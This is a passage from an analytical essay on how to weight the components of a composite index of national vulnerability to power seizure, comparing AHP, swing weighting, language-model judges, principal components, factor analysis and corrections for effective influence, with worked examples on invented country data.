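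The AHP scale seems to spread weights out. In the weights the OECD reports for the technology index, the largest was three times the smallest with budget allocation (0.18 against 0.06) and five times with AHP (0.25 against 0.05). Some of that difference may come from who answered.

A separate problem is that the upper limit of 9 can make an expert with perfectly coherent views fail the consistency test. An expert might think the army five times as important as elites, and elites five times as important as a minor fourth factor. The army should then be 25 times as important as that factor, but the highest available answer is 9. The answers 5, 5 and 9 have a consistency ratio of 0.101, which is too high to pass.

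A more serious objection, which applies equally to budget allocation, is that experts judge importance but the formula uses their answers as trade-offs, a conflict that Munda and Nardo pointed out. The OECD says that AHP weights are trade-offs and warns against reading them as measures of importance, yet the questionnaire in d'Hombres's slides asks, "Which indicator do you feel is more important?" An expert who says that the army is three times as important as AI has not agreed that one civil-military point offsets three AI points, and may not know what a point represents.

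### Rank reversal

The longest-running dispute about AHP concerns a case in which this mismatch changes the winner. The full method also scores the options themselves, and on each criterion it rescales their scores to add up to 1. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a Short-coming of Saaty's Method of Analytic Hierarchies*, showed what can happen when someone adds an option. Their example has three options and three equally weighted criteria:

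| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total, three options | Total with a copy of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Q ranks first until an exact copy of it is added to the list, and then P ranks first. On criterion 1, where Q is strong, the copy raises the sum of the scores from 11 to 20, so each point is worth just over half as much after rescaling. On criterion 2, where P is strong, the sum rises only from 11 to 12. Each criterion still has a weight of one third, but the trade-off rates between the criteria have changed, although nobody decided to change them.

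Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, concluded that the rankings AHP produces this way are arbitrary. Saaty replied the same year that a new option can be a good reason to change one's mind. For example, a collector may want a print less after learning that there are many copies. For cases where the order should stay fixed, he pointed to a second form of AHP that scores each option against a set standard instead of against the other options.

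Saaty's defence of rank reversal doesn't apply to countries, because a state doesn't become safer when another state with the same weaknesses is added to the index. The second form is suitable for countries. A builder who takes only the weights from AHP, and scores countries between fixed end points, can add any number of countries without reordering the rest. The problem returns if the end points are the lowest and highest values in the current data, because a new country with an extreme value then stretches the scale and makes existing differences on it count for less.

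### Swing weighting

Swing weighting removes the mismatch by putting the end points into the question. The builder describes the best and worst level of each component, and the expert compares the moves between them. For the vulnerability index, the question might read:

> Imagine a country at its least vulnerable on all four components. Several independent commands must approve any use of troops at home, and five suppliers share the army's AI systems equally. Now suppose only one component moves to its most vulnerable level. For civil-military relations, that means one general can order the troops out alone, and for AI, that one supplier provides every system. Which of the four possible moves would make a seizure of power easiest? Give that move 100 points and score the other three against it, so that a move that matters half as much gets 50.

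The full question would describe the institutional and elite levels in the same way. Suppose an expert gives 100 to civil-military relations, 80 to AI, 60 to institutions and 40 to elites. Dividing by the total of 280 gives weights of 0.36, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.14. The expert's ratings imply that 10 civil-military points offset 12.5 AI points. With these weights, Country A scores 58 and Country B scores 40.

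The method also works when the scale changes. Narrowing the army-loyalty rating from 0–10 to 3–8, as in the earlier example, halves the number of rating points between best and worst. An expert who considers each rating point equally serious should now give the move between them 50 instead of 100. The lower weight cancels the effect of the new scale, so the exchange rate stays as the expert set it. AHP lacks this correction because an expert would answer "How important is the army?" the same way before and after the change.

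The method works only if experts pay attention to the ranges. Some will skim the descriptions and give their usual opinion of how much the army matters. The index's builder can check by asking a few of them again with a narrower range for the army and seeing whether the weight they give it falls.

A second check tests whether a weighted sum is appropriate. The builder asks the same expert to score the four improvements again, starting from a country that is as vulnerable as possible on every component. If the expert thinks, as Davidson and colleagues do, that the risk factors reinforce one another, the two sets of scores will differ, and constant weights won't fit. AHP doesn't allow this check, because its questions don't include the country's levels on the other components.

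Conjoint analysis also elicits trade-offs. Respondents rank whole imaginary countries, and a statistical model estimates the weights that best explain their rankings. The OECD notes that the method needs a large sample and many answers from each person, which rules it out for a panel of 15 specialists.

For four components, the methods differ only modestly in the effort they require from an expert, who fills in one budget of four numbers, makes six AHP comparisons, or picks the largest swing and scores the other three. The gap widens with longer lists because AHP requires n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n items. Twenty institutional indicators would need 190, and d'Hombres recommends AHP only for fewer than ten. Swing weighting takes more work from the index's builders, who have to describe eight end points in words that both a general and a software engineer will understand. That work is worth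 doing anyway, because nobody can interpret an index's scores if its builders can't describe its end points.

### Language models as judges

Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers have begun asking large language models for the judgements. The workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* discussed replacing or supplementing human experts with simulated ones. It recommended using the simulated experts in a structured process like those designed for people.

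Much of the 2026 work with AHP has tested whether the models contradict themselves. In *Doc2AHP*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about films, hotels and beers and compare the criteria for choosing among them. In a test on family hotels, 71 percent of the matrices from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, met the 0.1 consistency limit, as did 89 percent of those from GPT-5.2. *CritLens*, by the same team (2026), covered a wider range of decisions, from electronics to health and finance, and only 67 of 117 matrices passed.

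Both systems then adjust the numbers automatically until every matrix passes. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) likewise repairs inconsistent matrices or has the model start again. These repairs lower the consistency ratio without adding any knowledge about hotels. When a human expert's judgments contradict each other, that is a reason to ask what the expert meant, and automatic repair removes the contradiction without asking.

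Han and colleagues compared the models' final decisions with the correct answers to legal questions. With AHP instructions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 73 to 78 percent, while the other three models' accuracy fell. This comparison tested only the answers, and a model can reach the right verdict with poor weights, particularly if most reasonable weights lead to the same verdict.

In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) studied the weights themselves. They had copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, play an intake worker, a doctor and a scheduler at a clinic, and rate the importance of waiting time, idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. When the clinic's description showed more overtime ahead and less of the day left, the ratings for overtime rose by between 1.7 and 3.0 points. Boresta and colleagues consider this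 a proper response to circumstances, and it may be for one clinic's schedule. In a country index with a single set of weights, the same shift would be another case of the urgency fault.

At first, each role gave its own concern more relative weight than the other roles did in all 12 comparisons. After three rounds in which the copies saw one another's scores, that difference clearly remained in only 3 of the 12 and had reversed in 6. When the copies also exchanged arguments, it remained in one. Budget allocation has an optional last phase in which the experts repeat the exercise until they converge, and under that standard this change would have counted as progress.

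In a second experiment, larger Qwen models chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department, one with shorter waits and the other with lower staffing needs. This is close to conjoint analysis, with a model as the respondent. When playing a patient or a physician, the 27-billion-parameter model picked the plan listed first about 82 percent of the time. The plans' features clearly helped predict the choices in only two of six combinations of model and role. An AHP questionnaire also lists one item in each pair first, so anyone giving one to a model should ask every question in both orders.

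Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones will probably contradict themselves less and pay less attention to order. Better models don't solve the problem of independence. A builder can run one model a hundred times and average the answers, which looks like a panel of a hundred. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such panels are worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their errors with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

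k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent judges. The nine models' errors correlated at 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2. However many such models someone adds, the total can't pass 1/r, or about 2.6.

Models that are more alike add even less. In *SynthAVE* (2026), errors correlated at 0.34 between models from different families and at 0.53 within a family, and 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Picking the strongest models doesn't help much either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones made a panel both more accurate and more independent.

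Repeated runs of a single model share the same training and differ only in the random choice of words, so their errors should correlate at least as strongly as those of two models from one family. If that correlation is 0.53, a hundred runs are worth fewer than two independent judges. These studies used questions with known answers, but nobody knows the right weight for the army, so nobody can calculate a model's errors about it. Still, there is little reason to expect the runs to be more independent on a harder question.

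A hundred similar answers would also make the weights look far more certain than they are. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked six models, ten times each, to answer a survey in the roles of six real cybersecurity professionals. The models' answers were stable from run to run, but they varied less than the professionals' answers and clustered near the middle of the scale. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using such models to try out a questionnaire and suggest hypotheses, but advise against replacing experts with them. Before a swing-weighting panel meets, a model could answer the draft questions to help find end points that panel members might misread.

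## The case for statistical weights: principal components and factor analysis

Budget allocation and AHP both depend on who sits on the panel. Advocates of statistical weights want to avoid using a panel, so they calculate the weights from the correlations among the indicators. Anyone with the same data and settings gets the same weights, so a government that dislikes its score can't blame the weights on experts from a rival country.

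Their second argument is that statistical weights can correct for double counting. A plain average favors whatever is measured by the most indicators, even if three ratings of judicial independence contain little more information than one. Correlations between indicators show this overlap. The OECD regards correcting for it as the only purpose of these weights, which are "not a measure of the theoretical importance" of an indicator.

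The third argument, and probably the best, is that statistical weights can reduce the effect of measurement error. Suppose five organizations rate the independence of each country's judges, and four agree closely while the fifth often contradicts them. A sensible average would give the fifth less weight, and the correlations show how much less, so nobody has to judge the organizations' reputations.

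Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting also needs no panel, but it gives each country the weights that favor it most instead of using correlations. The two main methods that use correlations are principal component analysis and factor analysis.

### Principal components, step by step

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of several variables that varies most from country to country. Karl Pearson described it in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed practical ways to compute it in 1933. The Institute for the Protection and Security of the Citizen's *State-of-the-art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development* (2002) explains it with a scatter of points that form a long, narrow ellipse. One of the two original axes accounts for 60 percent of the variance and the other for 40 percent. If the analyst turns the axes until one runs along the ellipse,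 that axis accounts for 95 percent, so a point's position along it captures nearly all the variation in the two original variables.

The same procedure works with four components. First the analyst standardizes them, so that the one with the widest spread doesn't dominate, and then calculates the correlation between each pair. Suppose, in an invented set of countries, that the political components rise and fall together while AI goes largely its own way:

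| | Institutional | Civil-military | Elite | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Civil-military | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Elite | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 |
| AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Next the analyst looks for the four weights that give the sum the largest variance. Scaling up all four weights would always increase the variance, so the analyst requires their squares to add up to 1. The solution satisfies Ra = λa, where R is the table of correlations and a is the list of weights. This equation has four solutions. Each solution's λ, called its eigenvalue, is the variance of the weighted sum, so the solution with the largest λ gives the first principal component. AHP uses the same kind of equation, with an expert's answers in place of the correlations.

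In this table the political components are interchangeable, so they share one weight, a, and AI has another, b. The equation reduces to two lines:

2.4a + 0.1b = λa

0.3a + b = λb

The larger solution is λ = 2.42, with b equal to 0.21a. Four standardized variables have a total variance of 4, so the first principal component explains 2.42/4, or about 61 percent, of it. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives about 0.31 for each political component and 0.07 for AI. If the index uses these as its stated weights, country A, which has weak institutions, scores 71, and country B, a well-ordered state with a lot of AI, scores 26.

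### What the weights respond to

Nothing in that calculation concerned coups. AI got a small weight because it correlates weakly with the other components. Here are the weights for other values of that correlation, with the political components still correlating at 0.7:

| Correlation of AI with each political component | Weight on each political component | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
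| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.36 | −0.08 |

In the last row, a government could lower its vulnerability score by handing all its military AI to a single supplier. Such a correlation could be real, if well-governed states adopt AI first, or it could arise by chance. The pilot index by Snell and colleagues covers 27 countries. In a sample of that size, if the true correlation is 0.1, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.19, so an estimate of −0.1 would not be unusual.

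PCA gives more weight to components that vary together, whether or not they help anyone seize power. Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* that PCA answers "what varies most?" and not "what matters most?" If AI made every seizure of power twice as likely to succeed, the correlations between components would stay the same, and so would the weights. If governments with weak courts began buying AI from single suppliers, the AI component's correlation with the others would rise and so would its weight, even though a given level of dependence on AI would be no more dangerous than before.

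Mazziotta and Pareto (2018) conclude in *Use and Misuse of PCA for Measuring Well-Being* that PCA tends to neglect indicators that correlate poorly with the rest, however important they are. They also conclude that scores from different years aren't comparable, because the weights change with every new data set. A country could rise in the ranking because the correlations among other countries' scores changed.

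The claim about double counting also fails for the first principal component. Suppose the builder adds a fourth political component that correlates with the other three as they do with one another. The new component is largely redundant, so a method that corrected for overlap would leave AI's weight roughly unchanged. But AI's weight falls by nearly a third, from 0.066 to 0.045. Under equal weights it would fall by only a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.20. The first principal component aligns closely with a large group of similar components, and more closely with each one added.

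Correlations can also be used to correct for overlap, but by a different method. In 1984 the European Communities built an index of regional problems from GDP per worker, GDP per head and unemployment. The first two are nearly the same, so the builders averaged them into one measure, rescaled it, and gave it the same weight as unemployment. Applying this method to the invented correlations would merge the three political components and give AI half the total weight. The same table can thus support a weight of 0.07 or 0.5 on AI, depending on whether the builder treats correlation as a sign of quality or of repetition.

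### Factor analysis and its settings

Factor analysis starts from a theory of why variables correlate. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a pattern in schoolboys' marks in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical notes apart. Any two rows of the correlation table were almost proportional. The correlations of classics with the other subjects, for example, were all about 1.2 times those of English. Spearman showed that this is what one would expect if each mark were a multiple of a single hidden quantity, plus something specific to that subject:

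xᵢ = αᵢF + eᵢ

F is the factor, αᵢ is the loading of variable i on it, and eᵢ is the part of variable i that the other variables don't share, including error. With more than one factor, each variable has a loading on each factor. PCA summarizes all the variance in the data, while factor analysis tries to separate the shared variance from the rest.

An index builder has to make several choices to get from loadings to weights, and the first is how to extract the factors. Most builders run PCA and treat the leading principal components as factors. An alternative is maximum likelihood, which models the shared variance separately.

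The builder then decides how many factors to keep, a decision the OECD calls "rather arbitrary". The Kaiser criterion drops any factor with an eigenvalue below 1, because such a factor explains less variance than a single variable. The Jolliffe criterion lowers the cutoff to 0.7. Some builders instead keep enough factors to explain 80 or 90 percent of the variance, or plot the eigenvalues and stop where the curve flattens.

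Next, the builder rotates the axes so that, as far as possible, each variable has a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the others. This changes the loadings and makes the factors easier to name. Finally, the builder assigns each variable to a factor and squares its loading on that factor, which gives the share of the variable's variance that the factor explains. The weights are these squares, rescaled to sum to 1.

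The OECD applies these steps to the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, using eight indicators and 23 countries. The first four eigenvalues are 3.3, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.9. The OECD would have kept three factors under the Kaiser criterion, but it kept four after resampling the 23 countries at random 1,000 times to see how far the eigenvalues varied. After rotation, Internet use, electricity and schooling load mainly on one factor, patents and technology exports on another, royalties and telephones on a third, and university enrolment in science on the fourth.

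The OECD then repeated the exercise with the other extraction method:

| Indicator | Weight with principal components | Weight with maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Royalties | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Internet | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Technology exports | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Telephones | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Electricity | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Schooling | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| University enrolment | 0.16 | 0.02 |

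University enrolment correlates with no other indicator above 0.33, so principal components analysis puts it on a factor of its own, with a loading of 0.96 and one of the largest weights in the index. Maximum likelihood counts only the variation an indicator shares with the others. The four common factors explain just 15 percent of the variation in enrolment, so its weight falls to 0.02. The choice of extraction method changes the weight eightfold, without any judgement about whether science students matter to a country's technology.

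Squaring the loadings also removes their signs. Technology exports have a loading of −0.64 on the factor that contains schooling, which means that countries with more schooling tended to export less technology. The weights do not show this conflict.

AI would be in the same position as university enrolment. In the invented table, the second eigenvalue is 0.98, and the factor behind it is almost entirely AI. Under the Kaiser criterion the builder drops this factor, and the squared loadings give AI a weight of about 0.015. Under the Jolliffe criterion the builder keeps it, and after rotation AI's weight is 0.29, more than that of any political component. Any component that is only weakly correlated with the others will tend to fall close to the Kaiser limit of 1, because a variable uncorrelated with all the others has an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

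A builder who wants AI to count for a lot, or for almost nothing, can therefore find a textbook rule that produces that weight. The result is still reproducible in the narrow sense that others can rerun the code. But the builder exercises the same freedom that an expert panel exercises in public, through settings that few readers will check. Builders who use factor analysis should publish the extraction method, the retention rule and the rotation before they calculate any scores.

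Principal components and factor analysis also need enough countries. The OECD lists rules of thumb that range from three countries per indicator to at least 200 cases in all. An index with four components that covered most of the world's states would meet many of these rules. The pilot by Snell and colleagues has 117 indicators and 27 countries, so it would meet none of them.

### Signs of one thing or parts of a whole

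Whether correlations should affect the weights at all depends on how the indicators relate to the thing measured. In reflective measurement, the indicators are effects of one hidden quantity. Mazziotta and Pareto give the example of intelligence, which affects the answers to every question on a test. If η is the hidden quantity, then

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

which is Spearman's equation in different letters. The indicators should correlate because they have a common cause. They are also interchangeable, since a test with one question fewer still measures intelligence. An indicator that correlates poorly with the rest is probably a bad indicator, and a low weight is what it deserves.

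In formative measurement, the indicators are the parts that make up the thing measured:

η = Σγᵢxᵢ + ζ

where the γs are weights and ζ is whatever the list of parts leaves out. Wellbeing is the usual example. Better health raises it even if income stays the same, and there is no reason why health and clean air should go together. Dropping an indicator changes what the index measures. A part that correlates with nothing else may be the most important one, because no other indicator can stand in for it.

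Mazziotta and Pareto argue that PCA belongs with reflective measurement, because its weights come from correlations that a formative model treats as irrelevant. It only looks formative because a principal component is a weighted sum of indicators. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues, who include Mazziotta, attribute the problem to the correlations among the chosen indicators rather than to the measurement model, but their advice is much the same. They consider PCA reasonable within a domain whose indicators should move together, which is how the Social Progress Index uses it, but not for combining separate domains.

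Judicial independence is a good candidate for statistical weights. If a country's judges are independent, the government will tend to obey their rulings, will not sack them for inconvenient ones, and will lose some cases that it badly wanted to win. Ratings of these things all reflect the same trait, but some will be noisier than others. Factor analysis can identify the noisy ones better than a panel of experts could.

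The four components of the vulnerability index measure separate obstacles to a power seizure. A plotter has to deal with independent courts, a loyal army, dispersed wealth and several AI suppliers, and a country can lack one of these and have the rest. If the AI component correlates with none of the other three, it measures a source of danger that they don't, but PCA would give it almost no weight because it is uncorrelated.

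The method may not fit even within a component. The number of officers who must approve a deployment and the number of commands around the capital are separate safeguards. An army might have either without the other, so a low correlation between them wouldn't mean one was badly measured. The same is true of reliance on a single supplier of military AI and the share of casework that AI systems handle. In this index, statistical weights probably suit most of the institutional indicators and few of the others.

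### How International IDEA divides the work

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, makes this distinction in practice. *The Global State of Democracy Indices* (Tufis and Hudson, 2026) describes how it combines 155 indicators from 23 data sets into scores for 174 countries from 1975 to 2025. The scores cover four attributes of democracy, divided into 17 subattributes.

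International IDEA uses item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, for most subattributes. The model treats each rating of a country as the answer to an exam question. Some questions are harder than others, and some better separate strong candidates from weak ones. The model uses all the answers to estimate where the country stands on a hidden trait, with a margin of error. Ratings that track the trait closely have more influence on the estimate, so the weights come from the data. At higher levels, International IDEA often uses Bayesian factor analysis, which gives the same kind of estimate but needs nearly complete data.

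| What International IDEA combines | How |
|---|---|
| Indicators of 12 subattributes, including judicial independence | Item response model |
| Civil liberties and political equality, two further subattributes | Item response models for their parts, such as press freedom, then Bayesian factor analysis |
| Inclusive suffrage | Weighted average of two indicators |
| Local democracy | Multiplication of two indices |
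| Electoral participation | Nothing to combine: turnout only |
| Subattributes of Rights and of Rule of Law | Bayesian factor analysis |
| Subattributes of Participation | Item response model |
| Subattributes of Representation | Bayesian factor analysis of five, then multiplication by suffrage |
| The four attributes | Not combined |

Representation is the most useful row for anyone weighting AI. Five of its subattributes, such as credible elections and free parties, correlate strongly, and factor analysis merges them into a score for how openly parties can compete. Suffrage doesn't correlate strongly with that score, so PCA would have given it little weight, like AI in the invented table. International IDEA instead treats competition and suffrage as necessary conditions, because an openly contested election isn't representative if half the adults can't vote. It multiplies the two scores,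 so a country with a zero on either gets a zero for Representation.

International IDEA, in the last row, publishes no overall democracy score, so it doesn't have to decide how much Rights should count relative to Participation. An index of vulnerability to power seizure is meant to produce one number, which requires deciding how much each component counts.

International IDEA applies statistical models where theory clearly supports a single trait, but also where indicators "generally showed very high levels of covariation". Rule of Law may be an example of the second case. It combines judicial independence with freedom from corruption and from violence, and a state could suppress violence while controlling its judges. Wilks showed that the choice of weights matters less when the parts correlate strongly, so using a statistical model here probably does little harm, though it would do much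 more in an index whose parts barely correlate.

Before combining the indicators in each index, International IDEA checks their correlations, most of which are between 0.6 and 0.9, and whether one factor fits better than two or three. It also calculates Cronbach's alpha, the measure of internal consistency that appears in Rozeboom's formula. The lowest alpha is 0.713, and 16 of the 28 are above 0.90.

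Alpha is a weak safeguard, however. For k standardized variables with an average correlation of r, it equals kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]. The four invented components have an average correlation of 0.4, which gives an alpha of 0.73, above the common threshold of 0.7, even though one of them is almost uncorrelated with the others.

### Could vulnerability be a single trait?

Defenders of statistical weights can reply that the four components may all reflect one underlying condition, a general weakness in a state's defences against capture, which shows up in its courts, armed forces, distribution of wealth and contracts for military AI. A government that can't stop a minister from bullying judges may also be unable to stop a general from buying from a friend's company. If the components do share this underlying cause, factor analysis is the right way to weight them.

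The obvious evidence, high correlations and a well-fitting factor model, proves little. The invented table passes Spearman's test perfectly, because one factor with loadings of 0.84 on each political component and 0.12 on AI reproduces every correlation in it (0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7, and 0.84 × 0.12 is about 0.1). But any three things with a common cause, plus a fourth that happens to correlate slightly with them, could produce the same table.

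VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, propose a stricter test. If the indicators are only signs of one hidden trait, anything outside the model can be related to them only through that trait. An outside variable must therefore be related to each indicator in proportion to the indicator's loading. For any two groups of countries, the difference in average score on indicator i, divided by its loading, should equal the difference on indicator j divided by its loading:

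(difference in xᵢ)/λᵢ = (difference in xⱼ)/λⱼ

The outside variable can be almost anything, and it needn't be a cause or an effect of the trait. The test therefore requires no records of seizures, which makes it suitable for an event that has never happened.

National wealth would be a good variable to start with. Suppose that rich countries score 0.8 standard deviations lower than poor ones on each political component. With loadings of 0.84 for the political components and 0.12 for AI, the single-trait model predicts that rich countries also score about 0.11 lower on AI. If they instead score 0.5 higher, because they adopted AI first, the model is wrong. With real data, an analyst must also allow for sampling error, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt provide statistical methods for this.

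They tried the test on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a short questionnaire that researchers commonly treat as measuring one thing. When they compared the answers with later deaths, they found strong evidence that no single trait accounts for all the scale's links with mortality. An index that combines courts with computing contracts seems unlikely to pass the test if even a questionnaire whose items are all about satisfaction with life can fail it.

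Reforms offer an even more direct test. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that if a randomized treatment changes one indicator but not another, the single-trait model is false. Governments don't reform at random, but a law that made an army buy its AI from five suppliers instead of one would lower the AI score within a few years. If the law did this by reducing a general weakness, it would also make judges more independent and generals more loyal, which seems unlikely.

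Passing all these tests would still leave defenders with another problem. The standard way to estimate a country's position on a single factor weights each variable by its loading divided by its unexplained variance. With the invented correlations, AI's weight would be about 0.014. If vulnerability were one trait, the AI component would be a very poor sign of it, and the builders could drop it with almost no effect on the scores. The remaining index would measure ordinary political weakness, which Davidson and colleagues think misses the danger that AI poses to established democracies.

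## Does a stated weight deliver the influence it promises?

Stated weights, such as equal weights or "40 percent for AI", are part of an index's formula. Most readers will expect a 40 percent weight to mean that AI accounts for about 40 percent of the differences between countries' scores, but a component's actual share can be far from its stated weight.

A component's effective influence is how strongly it moves the final score across countries, measured here by its squared correlation with the index. When the relationship is a straight line, the squared correlation is the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if every country had the same score on that component. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) proposes a slightly more general measure, Karl Pearson's correlation ratio, which fits a curve instead of a line and equals the squared correlation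 when the relationship is a straight line.

### Where influence comes from

Suppose component i has a stated weight wᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and its correlation with component j is rᵢⱼ. The variance of the weighted sum is

Var(S) = Σᵢ wᵢ²σᵢ² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ wᵢwⱼσᵢσⱼrᵢⱼ

The covariance of component i with the index is σᵢ × Σⱼ wⱼσⱼrᵢⱼ, where rᵢᵢ = 1. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, and squaring that gives

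effective influence of i = (Σⱼ wⱼσⱼrᵢⱼ)² / Var(S)

With four components, the sum in the numerator has four terms, and the component's own weight appears in only one of them. The other three depend on the other components' weights and spreads and on how strongly those components correlate with this one.

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two, publications have an influence of 0.78. (The article gives 0.016 for each of the other two, but its own formula gives 1/9, or 0.11.) The dean can remove this imbalance by standardizing the scores. But if teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, each then has an influence of 0.66 and publications have only 0.23, so teaching counts almost three times as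 much as publications despite their equal weights.

With equal weights, AI has much less influence on the index than each political component does. In the invented correlation table from the previous section, the political components correlate at 0.7 with one another and at 0.1 with AI. With standardized scores and weights of 0.25, each political component's covariance with the index is 0.25 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.625, and AI's is 0.25 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.325. The variance of the index is 0.55, so each political component has an influence of 0.625²/0.55, or about 0.71, and AI has an influence of 0.325²/0.55, or about 0.19. The four influences add up to more than 1 because the variance that the political components share counts towards the influence of each.

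Raising AI's stated weight to 0.4 and cutting the others to 0.2 each increases AI's influence only to 0.43, still below the 0.55 of each political component. If AI correlated at −0.3 with each political component, equal weights would give it an influence of 0.002. A reader could then learn almost nothing about a country's total from its AI score, even though AI would make up a quarter of the formula.

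### Gaps in published indices

Paruolo and colleagues measured influence in six well-known indices. This table shows two components from each of five of them:

| Index | Component | Stated weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index 2009 | Income | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| | School enrolment | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Times Higher Education ranking 2008 | Opinion of employers | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| | Teachers per student | 0.20 | 0.21 |
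| Index of African Governance 2008 | Rule of law | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| | Human development | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| | Sustainable world | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Human Development Index 2010 | Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| | Income | 0.33 | 0.90 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, income had three times the weight of school enrolment but almost the same influence. All four of the index's indicators correlated at 0.7 or more, so each ranked countries in much the same way, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". This is Wilks's result again, and here it means that the choice of weights had little effect. In the university ranking, where correlations were low, employers' opinions had half the weight of the teacher-student ratio but more than twice its influence. The Sustainable Society Index had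 the widest gap between weight and influence, because some of its components correlated negatively.

The three components of the 2010 Human Development Index had nearly the equal influence that their weights suggest. The index switched to a geometric mean that year, but Paruolo and colleagues found that an arithmetic mean would have been just as balanced, because the components had similar spreads and correlations. The components of an index that combines courts, armies, wealth and computing contracts are unlikely to be this similar.

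The European Skills Index is a closer parallel to the vulnerability index because one of its three parts, skills matching, correlates weakly with the other two. According to Kovacic, the squared correlations with equal weights are 0.41 for skills matching and 0.64 and 0.66 for the other parts. PCA would have reduced the weight of skills matching to 0.23 and its influence to 0.27. The index's adjusted weights instead give skills matching 0.40 and the other two parts 0.30 each.

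### Correcting the weights

Adjustments like that one can be calculated exactly. In *Purely analytic composites*, André Beauducel and Ned Kock start from the influence the builder wants and work back to the weights. With standardized components, a list of weights w gives covariances with the index of Rw, where R is the correlation matrix. If the builder wants these covariances to be proportional to a list of targets W, then Rw must be proportional to W, and so

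w ∝ R⁻¹W

where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R. Earlier methods, including Wilks's, approached the answer by repeated approximation. Paruolo and colleagues had already published an equivalent formula, which also allows for unequal spreads by dividing each weight by its component's standard deviation.

For equal influence, every target is 1. With the invented correlations, the three political components share a weight a and AI has a weight b:

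2.4a + 0.1b = 1

0.3a + b = 1

The solution is a = 0.380 and b = 0.886. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.19 for each political component and 0.44 for AI. With these weights, all four components have an influence of 0.49. PCA solves almost the same pair of equations on the same table and gives AI a weight of 0.07.

Unequal targets have to be entered as the square roots of the desired influences, because influence is a squared correlation. A builder who wants AI to have twice the influence of each political component has to enter the square root of 2, which gives AI a weight of 0.55. Entering 2 gives AI a weight of 0.65 and four times the influence.

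The table applies these weights to the scores of two of the five invented countries, A with its weak institutions and B with its heavy use of AI. The influence figures come from the invented correlations.

| Weights | Each political component | AI | Influence of each political component | Influence of AI | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 71 | 26 |
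| Equal stated weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 60 | 38.8 |
| "40 percent for AI" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 51 | 49 |
| Corrected for equal influence | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| Corrected for double influence of AI | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 42.3 | 59.0 |

Two index builders could both honestly say that they treat the four components equally, but one would rank country A as more vulnerable and the other would rank country B higher.

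Beauducel and Kock tested the formula on simulated populations with five indicators, two of which had twice the weight of the others and so should have had four times the influence. Ordinary weights produced this ratio when all the correlations were nearly the same, but not when they varied widely. The corrected weights produced it every time, which follows from the algebra.

### What the correction costs

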